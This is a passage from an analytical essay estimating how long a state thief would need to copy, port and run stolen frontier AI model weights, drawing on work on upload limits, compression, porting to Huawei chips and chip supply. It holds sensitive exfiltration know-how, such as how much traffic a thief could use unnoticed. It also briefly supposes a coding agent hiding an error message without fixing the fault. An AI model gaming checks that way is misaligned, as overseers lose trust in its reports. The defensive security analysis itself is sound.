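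Even if the total delay were the same, the thief would have a reason to compress the weights, because the developer can interrupt a transfer it notices but not training in another country.

Developers can't do much to make their weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the compressed file grew by only 3% to 10%. That would add less than three weeks to the 188-day transfer and a few hours to the 3.7-day one.

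### How low a developer can set the limit

A developer can't cut its outbound traffic to zero, because it has to send customers the model's answers. Whether copying takes hours or months therefore depends on how much data the service has to send out compared with the size of the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for strict upload limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He argued that the lifetime output of a developer's best model should be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. If the model were going to produce far more text than it was trained on, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. The usual rule for dividing up a training budget is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so model size, training data and lifetime output should all stay roughly proportional.

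A developer can also make the output much smaller. In Greenblatt's scheme, it keeps the powerful model in an inner data centre and puts copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside that centre. The weaker model can predict most of what the powerful one will write, so the inner data centre only has to send corrections. Customers' questions don't count towards the limit because they travel inwards.

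He illustrated this with a then-hypothetical GPT-6 whose compressed weights filled 100 TB. If it wrote a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. Even a thief who took over the entire outbound connection for the model's whole life couldn't get a complete copy out.

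This result depends on the optimistic compression. In a small experiment, Fabien Roger compressed output to less than 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 bits per token looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, the same as the weights.

Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that developers could use upload limits to rule out, fairly cheaply, any theft that didn't get past a data centre's physical security. He gave a 60% chance that the limits would be a useful defence without that guarantee, but said he wasn't a security expert. A reply to a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* called the comparable scale of output and weights "a core assumption" of the method.

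That assumption now looks doubtful for widely used models. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. The text figure is a rough guess, scaled up from the traffic of OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models. A commenter put both the model and each data centre's daily text at 1 to 10 TB, and others broadly agreed. On either estimate, the service sends out as much data as the weights contain in about a day, whereas Greenblatt had hoped this would take the model's lifetime.

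Much of the problem is that models are smaller than the 100 TB Greenblatt had imagined. The same commenter cited Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which would fill 1.5 to 3 TB, and 6 trillion for Grok 5.

Compressing the text helps, but not enough to restore the original hope. For the 1 TB example, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives these minimum times to copy the model:

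- 1 day if the text leaves uncompressed.
- 5 days with compression by a general language model, which preserves the text exactly.
- 10 days if the compressing model has had extra training on the relevant subject.
- 20 days if the powerful model also rewrites its answers as briefly as possible, based on tests with mathematics and coding problems.

With a more radical method, copying the weights out would take 250 days. A small model drafts an answer and improves it by asking the powerful model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to be sent out. But this closed just 7% to 38% of the gap between the two models on harder tests, which is too little for a paying customer to accept.

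These worst cases assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. Another commenter objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A thief who could safely use a tenth of the traffic would need ten days instead of one. Different assumptions about this share explain most of the disagreement between the published estimates. In Brown and colleagues' estimate, the service sends out 3 TB of text a day, enough to carry their 3.6 TB model in 29 hours. They get 6,000 days only because they assume the thief can use one part in 5,000 of that traffic.

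Checking the output can reduce the share usable for a leak. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates from tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters that checking whether answers came from the model could slow a leak more than 200-fold, from about a day to over 200 days for a 1 TB model.

Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about egress limits. Commenting on *AI 2027*, he pointed to a trend towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and to signs that thieves could compress models more than he had thought. The reinforcement learning concerns him because a thief might need only what this later training added, which could be far smaller than the full weights. He guessed that the rival in the scenario would probably have managed a second theft.

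At least one developer uses these limits anyway. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that restricting outbound traffic makes the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. The company expected the limits to become tight enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, but it didn't publish the rate. In a 2025 report, Anthropic presented the measures as protection against thieves who don't work for a state, so the measures may not delay Chinese intelligence by months.

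Limits on outgoing data should work best for models that few people use. A model that serves a few dozen companies, as Mythos did in April, sends out far less than a public chatbot. If it produced 10 GB of text a day and the limit were set to match, copying 1 TB would take 100 days even if the thief used the whole allowance. Greenblatt suggested that the developer's own researchers could work on machines beside the model, so that most of the output they used never left the site. The newest models, which are the most valuable to steal, could therefore be the slowest to copy.

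### When copying governs the delay

In the illustrative schedule, the prepared thief needs 20 days of work after the file arrives, so copying makes up more than half of the delay if it takes longer than 20 days. For a 10 TB file, that means an average rate below 5.8 MB per second. The unprepared thief needs 60 days to assemble computing capacity, so copying delays that operation only if it takes more than 40 days, which means a rate below 2.9 MB per second.

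At the 1.3 MB per second implied by *AI 2027*, both thieves wait 90 days for the file and have a tuned model running at scale on day 110. The prepared thief gains nothing from preparing early, because the other thief can do the same work while the file is being copied.

Copying takes hours if the thief can use fast links, such as those between data centres, or if a service sends out so much audio and video that terabytes are a small part of its traffic. In these cases, a later step causes most of the delay. Copying takes months if the developer keeps the usable rate to around 1 MB per second and the file is still several terabytes after compression. If the service is popular and the limit is moderate, copying might take a careful thief one to three weeks, which is a significant delay but probably not the longest step.

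In Brown and colleagues' text-only case, the transfer takes 188 days. China lags by about 200 days, so the theft would leave a Chinese laboratory only about 12 days ahead of where it would have been anyway, before it had repaired or tested anything. Rinberg and colleagues likewise argue that if a leak lasts months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the copy is complete.

These times apply only if the file leaves over the network. Brown and colleagues exclude thieves with physical access to the data centre. A few terabytes fit on one portable drive, and an insider who carried it out would bypass the egress limit. Copying the file and transporting the drive would take perhaps a day or two. Redwood Research still counts it as "a big win" if network limits force thieves to carry the weights out, because a developer can search the few people who need to enter the building.

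## The view that moving to other chips and software takes longest

Stolen weights have to run on whatever chips the thief owns. American export controls keep many of Nvidia's best accelerators out of China, so a Chinese laboratory would probably have a mixture of Nvidia chips and Huawei Ascends. Analysts who expect porting to be the slowest step can cite TrendForce, a market research firm, which says that only Nvidia's chips used to support a new model on its release day and that other makers' chips typically lagged by months.

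*AI 2027* includes a version of this argument. After the theft, its fictional Chinese laboratory, DeepCent, "scrambles to get Agent-2 running efficiently". A footnote explains that DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over more chips of lower average quality, and that different kinds of chip are hard to connect. Its non-Nvidia chips also can't use CUDA, the Nvidia programming system that most AI software relies on. These problems make DeepCent's code more complicated, slower and more likely to fail.

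But the footnote also says that fixing these problems is "mostly a matter of effort and testing". With Agent-2's help, DeepCent comes close to American efficiency in about a month, and by August its main handicap is a shortage of computing power. The scenario therefore supports a porting delay of weeks and doesn't treat porting as the longest step. Part of the footnote is about training code, which a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need. The distinction matters because Chinese chips handle inference (running a trained model) well but struggle with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

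### What has to change when the chips change

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how to move a large model to Chinese chips. Its 46 authors, from Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on a machine that links 384 Ascend 910 chips.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) explains that the Ascend 910C can't calculate directly in FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format DeepSeek used to train R1. The engineers therefore first converted most of the weights to 8-bit integers (INT8). Both formats use one byte per weight, so the model still took up about 671 GB, but the formats space their values differently.

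INT8 spaces its values evenly across a range set by the largest weight in a group, so a single large weight can make all the small ones that share its scale inaccurate. If the largest weight is 1.27, the values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.004 rounds to zero. FP8 packs its values more closely near zero, so it could store the same weight with an error of at most about 6%.

Zuo and colleagues limit the damage by rescaling the weights before rounding them. A layer multiplies its weights, W, by its inputs, X. Multiplying W by a factor s and dividing X by the same factor leaves the product unchanged, so the engineers can look for the s that makes rounding do the least harm:

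s* = the value of s that minimises ‖Q(W·s)(s⁻¹·X) − WX‖

Here Q means rounding to 8-bit integers, and the double bars denote the size of the error. The engineers also keep the most sensitive operations in 16 or 32 bits. These steps require no further training, but they do require sample inputs and a way to calculate the correct value of WX.

Each operation in the model also needs a kernel for the new chip. Huawei supplies general-purpose kernels and a PyTorch adapter, which Zuo and colleagues say make porting "almost friction-free". That may be true of getting the model to produce correct answers, but to make it run fast, the same team wrote its own kernels for attention and for exchanging data between chips.

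The engineers then have to decide which part of the model goes on which chip. R1 is a mixture of experts, with 256 expert networks in most of its layers. The Huawei team generated text on 160 chips with two processors each. Each of the 320 processors held one expert, with duplicates filling the extra places. Another 96 chips processed users' prompts. DeepSeek's own layout for generating text used 144 Nvidia GPUs with several experts on each, so the team couldn't copy it. Loading the finished model from storage takes only about five minutes, so nearly all of the porting time is engineering.

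While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and it has to fit in memory alongside the weights. R1's attention design shrinks the cache by up to 93%. DeepSeek's V4 shrinks it further but stores several kinds of data in blocks of different sizes. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that vLLM's programmers needed complex rules to fit these blocks into memory.

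Because the experts are on different chips, every token must also cross the network repeatedly. With the experts spread over 256 processors, Huawei's machine took 149 microseconds to collect their results, compared with 360 on a cluster of Nvidia H800s. The machine's fast network partly makes up for its weaker chips. A thief with the same Ascend chips in ordinary servers would not have this advantage and would need a different layout.

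Any of these changes can introduce mistakes, so the engineers finish by comparing the model's outputs with a reference, such as the developer's own service or a simpler version of the model on other hardware.

### A 4-bit model on a chip without 4-bit arithmetic

Changing the number format can also change how many chips the thief needs. Suppose the illustrative 5-trillion-parameter model arrives in 4-bit form, at 2.66 TB including its scaling factors. The thief's chips don't support 4-bit arithmetic. Each has 128 GB of fast memory, with 100 GB left for weights after the KV cache and other data.

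| How the thief stores the weights | Size | Chips needed to hold one copy |
|---|---|---|
| In 4 bits, unpacked just before each calculation | 2.66 TB | 27 |
| In 8 bits | 5 TB | 50 |
| In 16 bits | 10 TB | 100 |

The 16-bit version is the easiest to get right, because it can reproduce the stored values exactly and almost any AI chip can calculate with them, but it needs nearly four times as many chips as the 4-bit version. Keeping the weights in 4 bits saves memory, but it requires writing kernels that unpack them quickly, and the unpacking takes some of the chip's time. The 8-bit version is a compromise that requires a conversion like the one Zuo and colleagues carried out.

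The larger formats can also be slower. When a model serves few users at once, its speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can read the weights from memory. Doubling the bytes per weight then roughly halves how fast each chip can produce text.

This problem affected DeepSeek V4-Pro on its release day. Software for AMD's MI355X accelerator couldn't use the model's 4-bit weights, so Shan and colleagues had to test an 8-bit version. Their launch-day tests on Nvidia's older H200 also used a different version from the one DeepSeek published. So a thief with only Nvidia chips might also have to convert the weights.

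### A slow run and an efficient one

The MI355X also shows that a model can run on a chip and still be too slow to be useful. On release day, V4-Pro ran on the AMD chip at one or two tokens per second for each user. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 8 to 17 minutes, and an agent that needs a million tokens to finish a task takes 6 to 12 days. Shan and colleagues called it "an unusable experience".

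By day 26, AMD's engineers had raised total output more than 100-fold. Nearly all the gain came from replacing general-purpose PyTorch code with kernels written for the chip. One of the two largest improvements came from getting the 4-bit experts working. But in early June, about six weeks after release, Shan and colleagues still couldn't run V4-Pro across several AMD servers with either of the main open inference stacks.

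A specialist team could do some work with a slow version of the model, for instance by leaving it to run overnight, and could start testing it while other engineers improved the speed. A fleet of research agents needs an efficient version because the fleet processes so many tokens and because each agent has to wait for its own output before taking the next step.

Even a well-tuned system has to give up some total output to respond faster to each user. In Huawei's tests, each Ascend chip produced a total of 1,943 tokens per second when each user waited about 50 milliseconds per token, but 538 when engineers cut the wait to 15 milliseconds. The million-token task would take about 14 hours at the slower setting and 4 at the faster one, but the faster setting would need more than three times as many chips for the same total output.

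### How quickly DeepSeek's models reached Huawei chips

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Huawei's cloud unit and SiliconFlow worked overtime during the Lunar New Year holiday to run it on Ascend chips. Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek* says they announced a public service on 1 February.

That was 12 days after R1's release. R1 has the same design as DeepSeek's V3, which had been public since 26 December, so engineers could have had 37 days to work with that design. Huawei said the service matched R1's performance on premium GPUs, but the detailed figures Zuo and colleagues published in June come from a later, more heavily optimised system. The table compares their results with figures for Nvidia chips, in tokens per second per accelerator.

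| System running R1 | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's benchmark | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang benchmark | 6,288 | 2,172 |

Huawei's chip generated text slightly faster than the H800s in DeepSeek's live service and 11% to 16% slower than the Nvidia chips in the benchmarks. The benchmarks are the fairer comparison because live traffic is less uniform. Huawei had an interest in the result, and the H100 generation was no longer Nvidia's newest. Still, porting to Ascend reduced speed much less than one might expect from the launch-day figures for AMD.

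The conversion to INT8 did little measurable harm. Zuo and colleagues ran 16 tests on their version and on DeepSeek's official service. Their version scored lower on 11 and higher on 5. The largest drop was 0.73 points, on a test of Chinese factual questions, while its score on another Chinese test was 2.13 points higher. The conversion is unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of this size are probably noise. None of the tests required an agent to work on one task for hours.

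V4 reached Huawei's chips even faster. Within hours of its launch in April 2026, Huawei announced "day zero" support on its new Ascend 950PR and 950DT chips, Chow and Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. DeepSeek had been serving some of its own customers from Huawei chips since launch day, according to Shan and colleagues. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said in *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) that its FlagOS software could already run V4-Flash, the smaller model, on several kinds of chip.

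But DeepSeek had already spent "the past few months" rewriting parts of V4's code and testing it with Huawei and another chip designer, Cambricon, according to people cited in Khaleej Times' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips*. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television blamed V4's late release on months of reworking software for Ascend.

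Those months are the best evidence for a long porting delay, but they probably overstate the time a thief would need. DeepSeek was finishing a new model design at the same time, and Huawei was introducing a new generation of chips. The state-linked source also had a reason to present a late product as a patriotic choice. A thief would need only a version that ran adequately, whereas DeepSeek was preparing a public service.

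Later thieves could also start from more published code. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend support for its main low-level libraries, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, judged Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". By 1 December, DeepSeek had published its production code for running V4.1 Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026) adds that the code covers calculation, communication, memory and scheduling, and already handles heavy traffic.

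A team with a stolen American model could reuse much of this for standard operations, but it would still have to write kernels for anything DeepSeek's models don't do, such as an unfamiliar form of attention.

### Faults that don't stop the model

Faults that slightly lower the quality of a ported model's text while leaving it fluent are more worrying than crashes, because they are harder to notice. index.vn, relaying the Chinese outlet 36Kr, says the main difficulty in adapting V4 was getting consistent results across different chips. The claim is second-hand, but the experience of better-documented companies makes it believable.

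Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The longest-lasting fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long prompts. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic then increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another fault, on the TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.

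The remaining fault was in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the TPU. Anthropic's code calculated the probability of each token in 16 bits, but the compiler moved some steps to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the system could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. When its engineers replaced the workaround with what they thought was a proper fix, they exposed a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens.

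That method failed only for certain model settings and numbers of simultaneous requests. The results also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Nvidia had a similar problem with V4-Pro in 2026. One kernel in its TensorRT-LLM inference stack worked only for models with an internal width of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro's is 7,168. At first, a check stopped the software with an error message. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers removed the check but left the kernel unchanged. The model then ran without crashing but produced corrupted output.

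| Fault | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days until the first fix, and up to two more weeks to reach every platform | Mounting complaints from users led to an investigation |
| Stray characters and code errors on TPUs | 8 days | The same investigation |
| TPU compiler fault | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, about 17 for Opus 3 | Anthropic saw it in Haiku 3.5, and user reports then pointed to Opus 3 |
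| Wrong width in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Over a week | Outside engineers traced the invalid output while benchmarking |

Anthropic's other records broadly match these dates. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, adds Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) mentions an earlier notice of a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1, probably the stray-character fault.

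Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing fault was also hard to find because it was rare. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers at random. Its score then falls by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 percentage points. To be reasonably confident that this wasn't chance, a tester would want the drop to be about twice the standard error, which requires roughly 14,000 questions in each of two runs:

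standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 14,000) ≈ 0.36 percentage points

The real drop would have been smaller, because Anthropic's misrouted requests got worse answers, not useless ones.

Rare faults matter more for agents because each task takes many requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a task that takes 50 requests has a 33% chance of being hit at least once. The fault at Anthropic wasn't random, since a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, but about 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

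### What a thief could compare the model with

A thief with no access to the developer's systems would have other ways to tell a good port from a bad one, so checking would not take the months that these cases might suggest.

If the developer sells the model, the thief can send the same questions to the public service, as Zuo and colleagues did with R1. This works less well when the service hides its token probabilities, since a working model can give different answers to the same question. It doesn't work for a model the developer uses only internally.

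The thief can also use the stolen file to run a plain reference version of the model, in 16 or 32 bits with no shortcuts. This version may be very slow, but it gives the token probabilities that the fast version should produce. Engineers can then compare the two token by token, which takes far fewer prompts than looking for a small drop in a test score. Anthropic found that the code with the compiler fault gave correct results on ordinary processors, so this comparison could have caught the fault. The comparison would also reveal the wrong width in Nvidia's kernel almost at once.

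Comparing the fast version with a slow one that the engineers wrote themselves won't reveal a mistake that both share. If the engineers have misunderstood the architecture, or lack a configuration or tokenizer file, the two versions may match exactly and both be wrong. Serious mistakes produce nonsense, but a subtle one might look like a limitation of the model. To detect it, the thief would have to compare the model's test scores with any that the developer had published.

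Much of the trouble in these cases also came from trying to achieve speed and scale. Anthropic fixed the compiler fault by switching to an exact method that was slightly less efficient. A specialist team could use the exact method from the start, with one kind of chip and a fixed number of simultaneous requests. It would also not need separate pools of servers, so it would avoid the routing fault.

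Claude remained useful to most of its customers despite these faults. Similar faults would be more likely to lower the quality of a thief's working system for a week or a month than to delay its first use. The risk is greatest for a fleet of research agents, because their long tasks give rare faults more chances to do harm and there is no large group of paying customers to complain.

### Whether AI agents can do the porting

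The AI Futures Project expects the stolen model, Agent-2, to help port itself. To do that, it would already have to be running, at least slowly. An agent on a system as slow as the AMD one was on release day might need a week or more for a million-token task. At first, the thief would do better to use an ordinary coding model that already runs well.

Kernel writing suits AI agents because a computer can check the result. An agent can compare a new kernel's output with that of a slower one, time both and try again. The work on V4 included a lot of kernel writing. AMD's engineers got their largest percentage gain from the first round of changes, which dealt with the easiest inefficiencies. DeepSeek's Ascend libraries would also give an agent working examples to adapt. They include support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels.

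Finding and fixing the silent faults would be harder to automate. Nvidia's engineers made an error message disappear without fixing the problem behind it, and a coding agent could easily do the same if its only test was whether the program ran. Anthropic's compiler fault changed when the engineers switched on debugging tools, so repeated attempts could give misleading results. Agents could help with this work too, but only if they had a good reference and thorough tests.

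The overall gain from AI agents depends on how the work divides between writing kernels and finding silent faults. Suppose porting takes 60 days, with 45 spent writing and tuning kernels and 15 spent looking for silent faults. If agents make the kernel work ten times faster but don't help with the faults, the total falls to about 20 days, a third of the original time. A claim that agents will reduce porting to a day or two therefore needs evidence that they can find silent faults as well as write fast kernels.

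### How porting changes the schedule

The illustrative schedule allows 5 days for final porting, which is too few for a move to Ascend. The R1 service took between 12 and 37 days, so two to four weeks is a reasonable guess for a practised team moving a fairly conventional model. The prepared thief would then finish between day 39 and day 53 instead of on day 30. If final porting took more than 14 days, it would be the longest remaining step.

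The unprepared thief takes 60 days to assemble enough chips. Tuning takes 14 days after porting, so porting adds to the delay only if it takes more than 46 days. If it took three months, as the V4 work perhaps did, the tuned model would be running on day 104, and porting would be the main cause of the delay. Porting is most likely to take this long when the design is unfamiliar and the team hasn't used the chips before.

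Early preparation would shorten the delay, as it did for Huawei with V4. A thief could also run the first copies on Nvidia chips and port the model to Ascend while the specialist team was using it. Nvidia chips can be hard to get. The Trump administration approved sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, but disagreements over the terms had held up shipments, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. But one or two clusters would be enough for a small team, so porting to Ascend would delay only the uses that need more Nvidia chips than the thief has.

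## The view that computing capacity takes longest to assemble

Even after porting the model, a thief needs accelerators to run it. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but each running copy occupies accelerators. Some analysts therefore expect large-scale use to begin only once the thief has gathered enough hardware, however quickly they obtained the weights.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, argues that compute (computing power) is the main American advantage. It says that talent, data and algorithms all matter but are "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", and that developers need chips to serve users as well as to train models. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The essay isn't about stolen weights, but its argument also applies to them, because a laboratory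 with ten times as many chips as another can run about ten times as many agents on the same model.

Money doesn't quickly solve a shortage of computing capacity. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

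New capacity also takes a long time to arrive. Huawei sent customers samples of its 950PR chip in January 2026 and planned full-scale shipments for the second half of the year, RTHK (2026) reported. Buildings at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI allows three months just to fit out a finished building with servers, which is longer than the 60 days the illustrative schedule gives for assembling capacity.

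Anthropic has a commercial interest in limiting its Chinese competitors. In its essay, it warns that a government with a new military AI capability could field it "in weeks, not years", which seems to conflict with the idea that hardware delays everything. Both claims can be true if a narrow use needs very few chips.

### How many chips each use needs

The calculation below uses the illustrative 5-trillion-parameter model in 4-bit form, which takes up 2.66 TB. The thief has Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with 128 GB of memory each. The other assumptions are:

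- The model activates either 50 billion or 500 billion parameters per token.
- A chip writes 1,000 tokens per second with 50 billion active parameters and 100 with 500 billion. The first figure is about half of what Huawei measured with DeepSeek-R1, which activates 37 billion. The second assumes that speed falls in proportion to the extra arithmetic.
- Each agent writes 20 tokens per second without a break.
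- For every ten chips that write answers, another six read prompts, as in Huawei's R1 system.

The number of chips needed to keep up with the agents is then:

chips = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip × 1.6

Just holding one copy of the model takes 27 chips in 4-bit form and up to 100 in 16-bit form, as calculated earlier. The number of active parameters does not affect this count. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, so 27 chips would be about 1/55,000 of that year's output.

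**A small cyber or research team.** If 20 people each run five agents, the formula gives 3 chips for the smaller number of active parameters and 32 for the larger, but the minimum depends on memory. To write the next token for 100 agents at once, the chips must read most or all of the weights. If 27 chips share the model, each holds about 99 GB. A 910C can read 3.2 TB per second, so one pass takes up to 31 milliseconds, within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 tokens per second. The newer 950PR has the same amount of memory but half the bandwidth, so a pass could take 62 milliseconds, which is too slow. Spreading the model over 54 chips halves these times and leaves room for overheads, so the table uses 54.

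A fleet of 30,000 research agents writes 600,000 tokens per second, a large enough workload that the formula determines the answer.

| Use | Chips with 50 billion active parameters | Chips with 500 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One copy in memory | 27 | 27 |
| 100 agents | 54 | 54 |
| 30,000 agents | 960 | 9,600 |
| 30,000 agents at half the assumed speed | 1,920 | 19,200 |

The last row allows for the gap between calculated and actual speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. Epoch AI checked its calculated speeds against a real model, Kimi K3, and found that Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

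The length of the agents' working text can matter even more. According to NVIDIA, requests in AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark of coding agents, average about 27,000 tokens and reach 131,000. Epoch AI's index assumes 262,000. Suppose the KV cache takes 70 KB per token, roughly what R1 needs. At 27,000 tokens per agent, the fleet's cache takes up 57 TB, and 600 chips with 100 GB free on each are just enough to hold it. At 262,000 tokens, the cache takes up 550 TB and needs about 5,500 chips.

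The fleet with 50 billion active parameters would then need nearly 5,900 chips instead of 960. The one with 500 billion would hardly be affected, since it already has 6,000 chips writing answers. Newer designs such as DeepSeek's V4 need a smaller cache. Agents also spend time waiting for tools, so they write fewer tokens. The benchmark assumes a typical wait of only one second, but a research agent might wait hours for an experiment to finish.

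### Why a public service is an unlikely use

A public service that writes a trillion tokens a day would need 18,500 to 185,000 chips on the same assumptions, and more at busy times. That requirement and the difference between chip generations both support Banerjee's argument that Russia couldn't match OpenAI's price. In Epoch AI's index, one GB300 can do as much agent work as eight H200s, the older Nvidia chips that the US government had allowed China to buy. Nvidia claims up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt, though this is the manufacturer's own figure. A thief with older chips would therefore have to spend several times as much on equipment and electricity to produce the same answers.

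Banerjee makes an exception for a stolen model that had never been released, but even then he assumes that the developer would respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief. That seems less certain now that the American government has made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to some models. A Chinese service might have no legal American competitor at home, and China's large cloud companies have economies of scale that Russia lacks.

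But a public service would make the theft easier to prove. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious service. A government that wanted to hide its theft would have good reason to keep the model private.

Banerjee thinks private use could be worth much more. In his example, a hypothetical GPT-8 makes OpenAI's AI research five times faster, and a thief who runs the model internally gets the same speedup. By the calculation above, getting that speedup would take hundreds or thousands of chips.

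### How much capacity China has

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's totals imply that Huawei's 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and its 950 as about 0.5. The measure leaves out memory and software, so Huawei's chips probably do somewhat less useful work than the totals suggest.

A Chinese thief might use Huawei's chips, smuggled chips or rented ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled supply, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* covers rentals. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, citing Reuters, reports that another large stock of chips is waiting in Hong Kong.

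| Source of capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000 |
| Capacity rented from cloud providers | 670,000 to 9 million |
| H200s awaiting permission to enter mainland China | about 600,000 |

These figures can't simply be added up, because the rented chips aren't in China and the upper estimate is closer to a limit on what is possible than a forecast. Huawei's output is also vulnerable to memory shortages. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

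Legal imports rose quickly during the year. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

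Nvidia then stopped the shipments. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after new American export rules, but Nvidia didn't explain the decision. Beijing has itself restricted imports of H200s to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, but it could perhaps let in some of the H200s in Hong Kong if it decided that a stolen model was important enough.

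China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, which is about a third of China's total. Two other estimates together also imply about 2 million. The post on rented compute puts worldwide sales since 2022 at 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says about 10% of the compute from those years ended up in China and 72% in the United States, which makes the American total about seven times China's. The research firm Bernstein similarly estimates that China was at 14% of the American level in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The 80,000 Hours figure of 16 times is much higher, perhaps because some totals include smuggled and rented chips and others don't. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out both.

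The difference hardly matters for the uses in the first table. The most demanding fleet there needs 19,200 chips, or about 15,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 1% of China's total, so it would be a small project for the Chinese state. DeepSeek could not run that fleet on its whole Huawei allocation, because the 16,000 chips that Huawei offered it come to only about 8,000 H100-equivalents.

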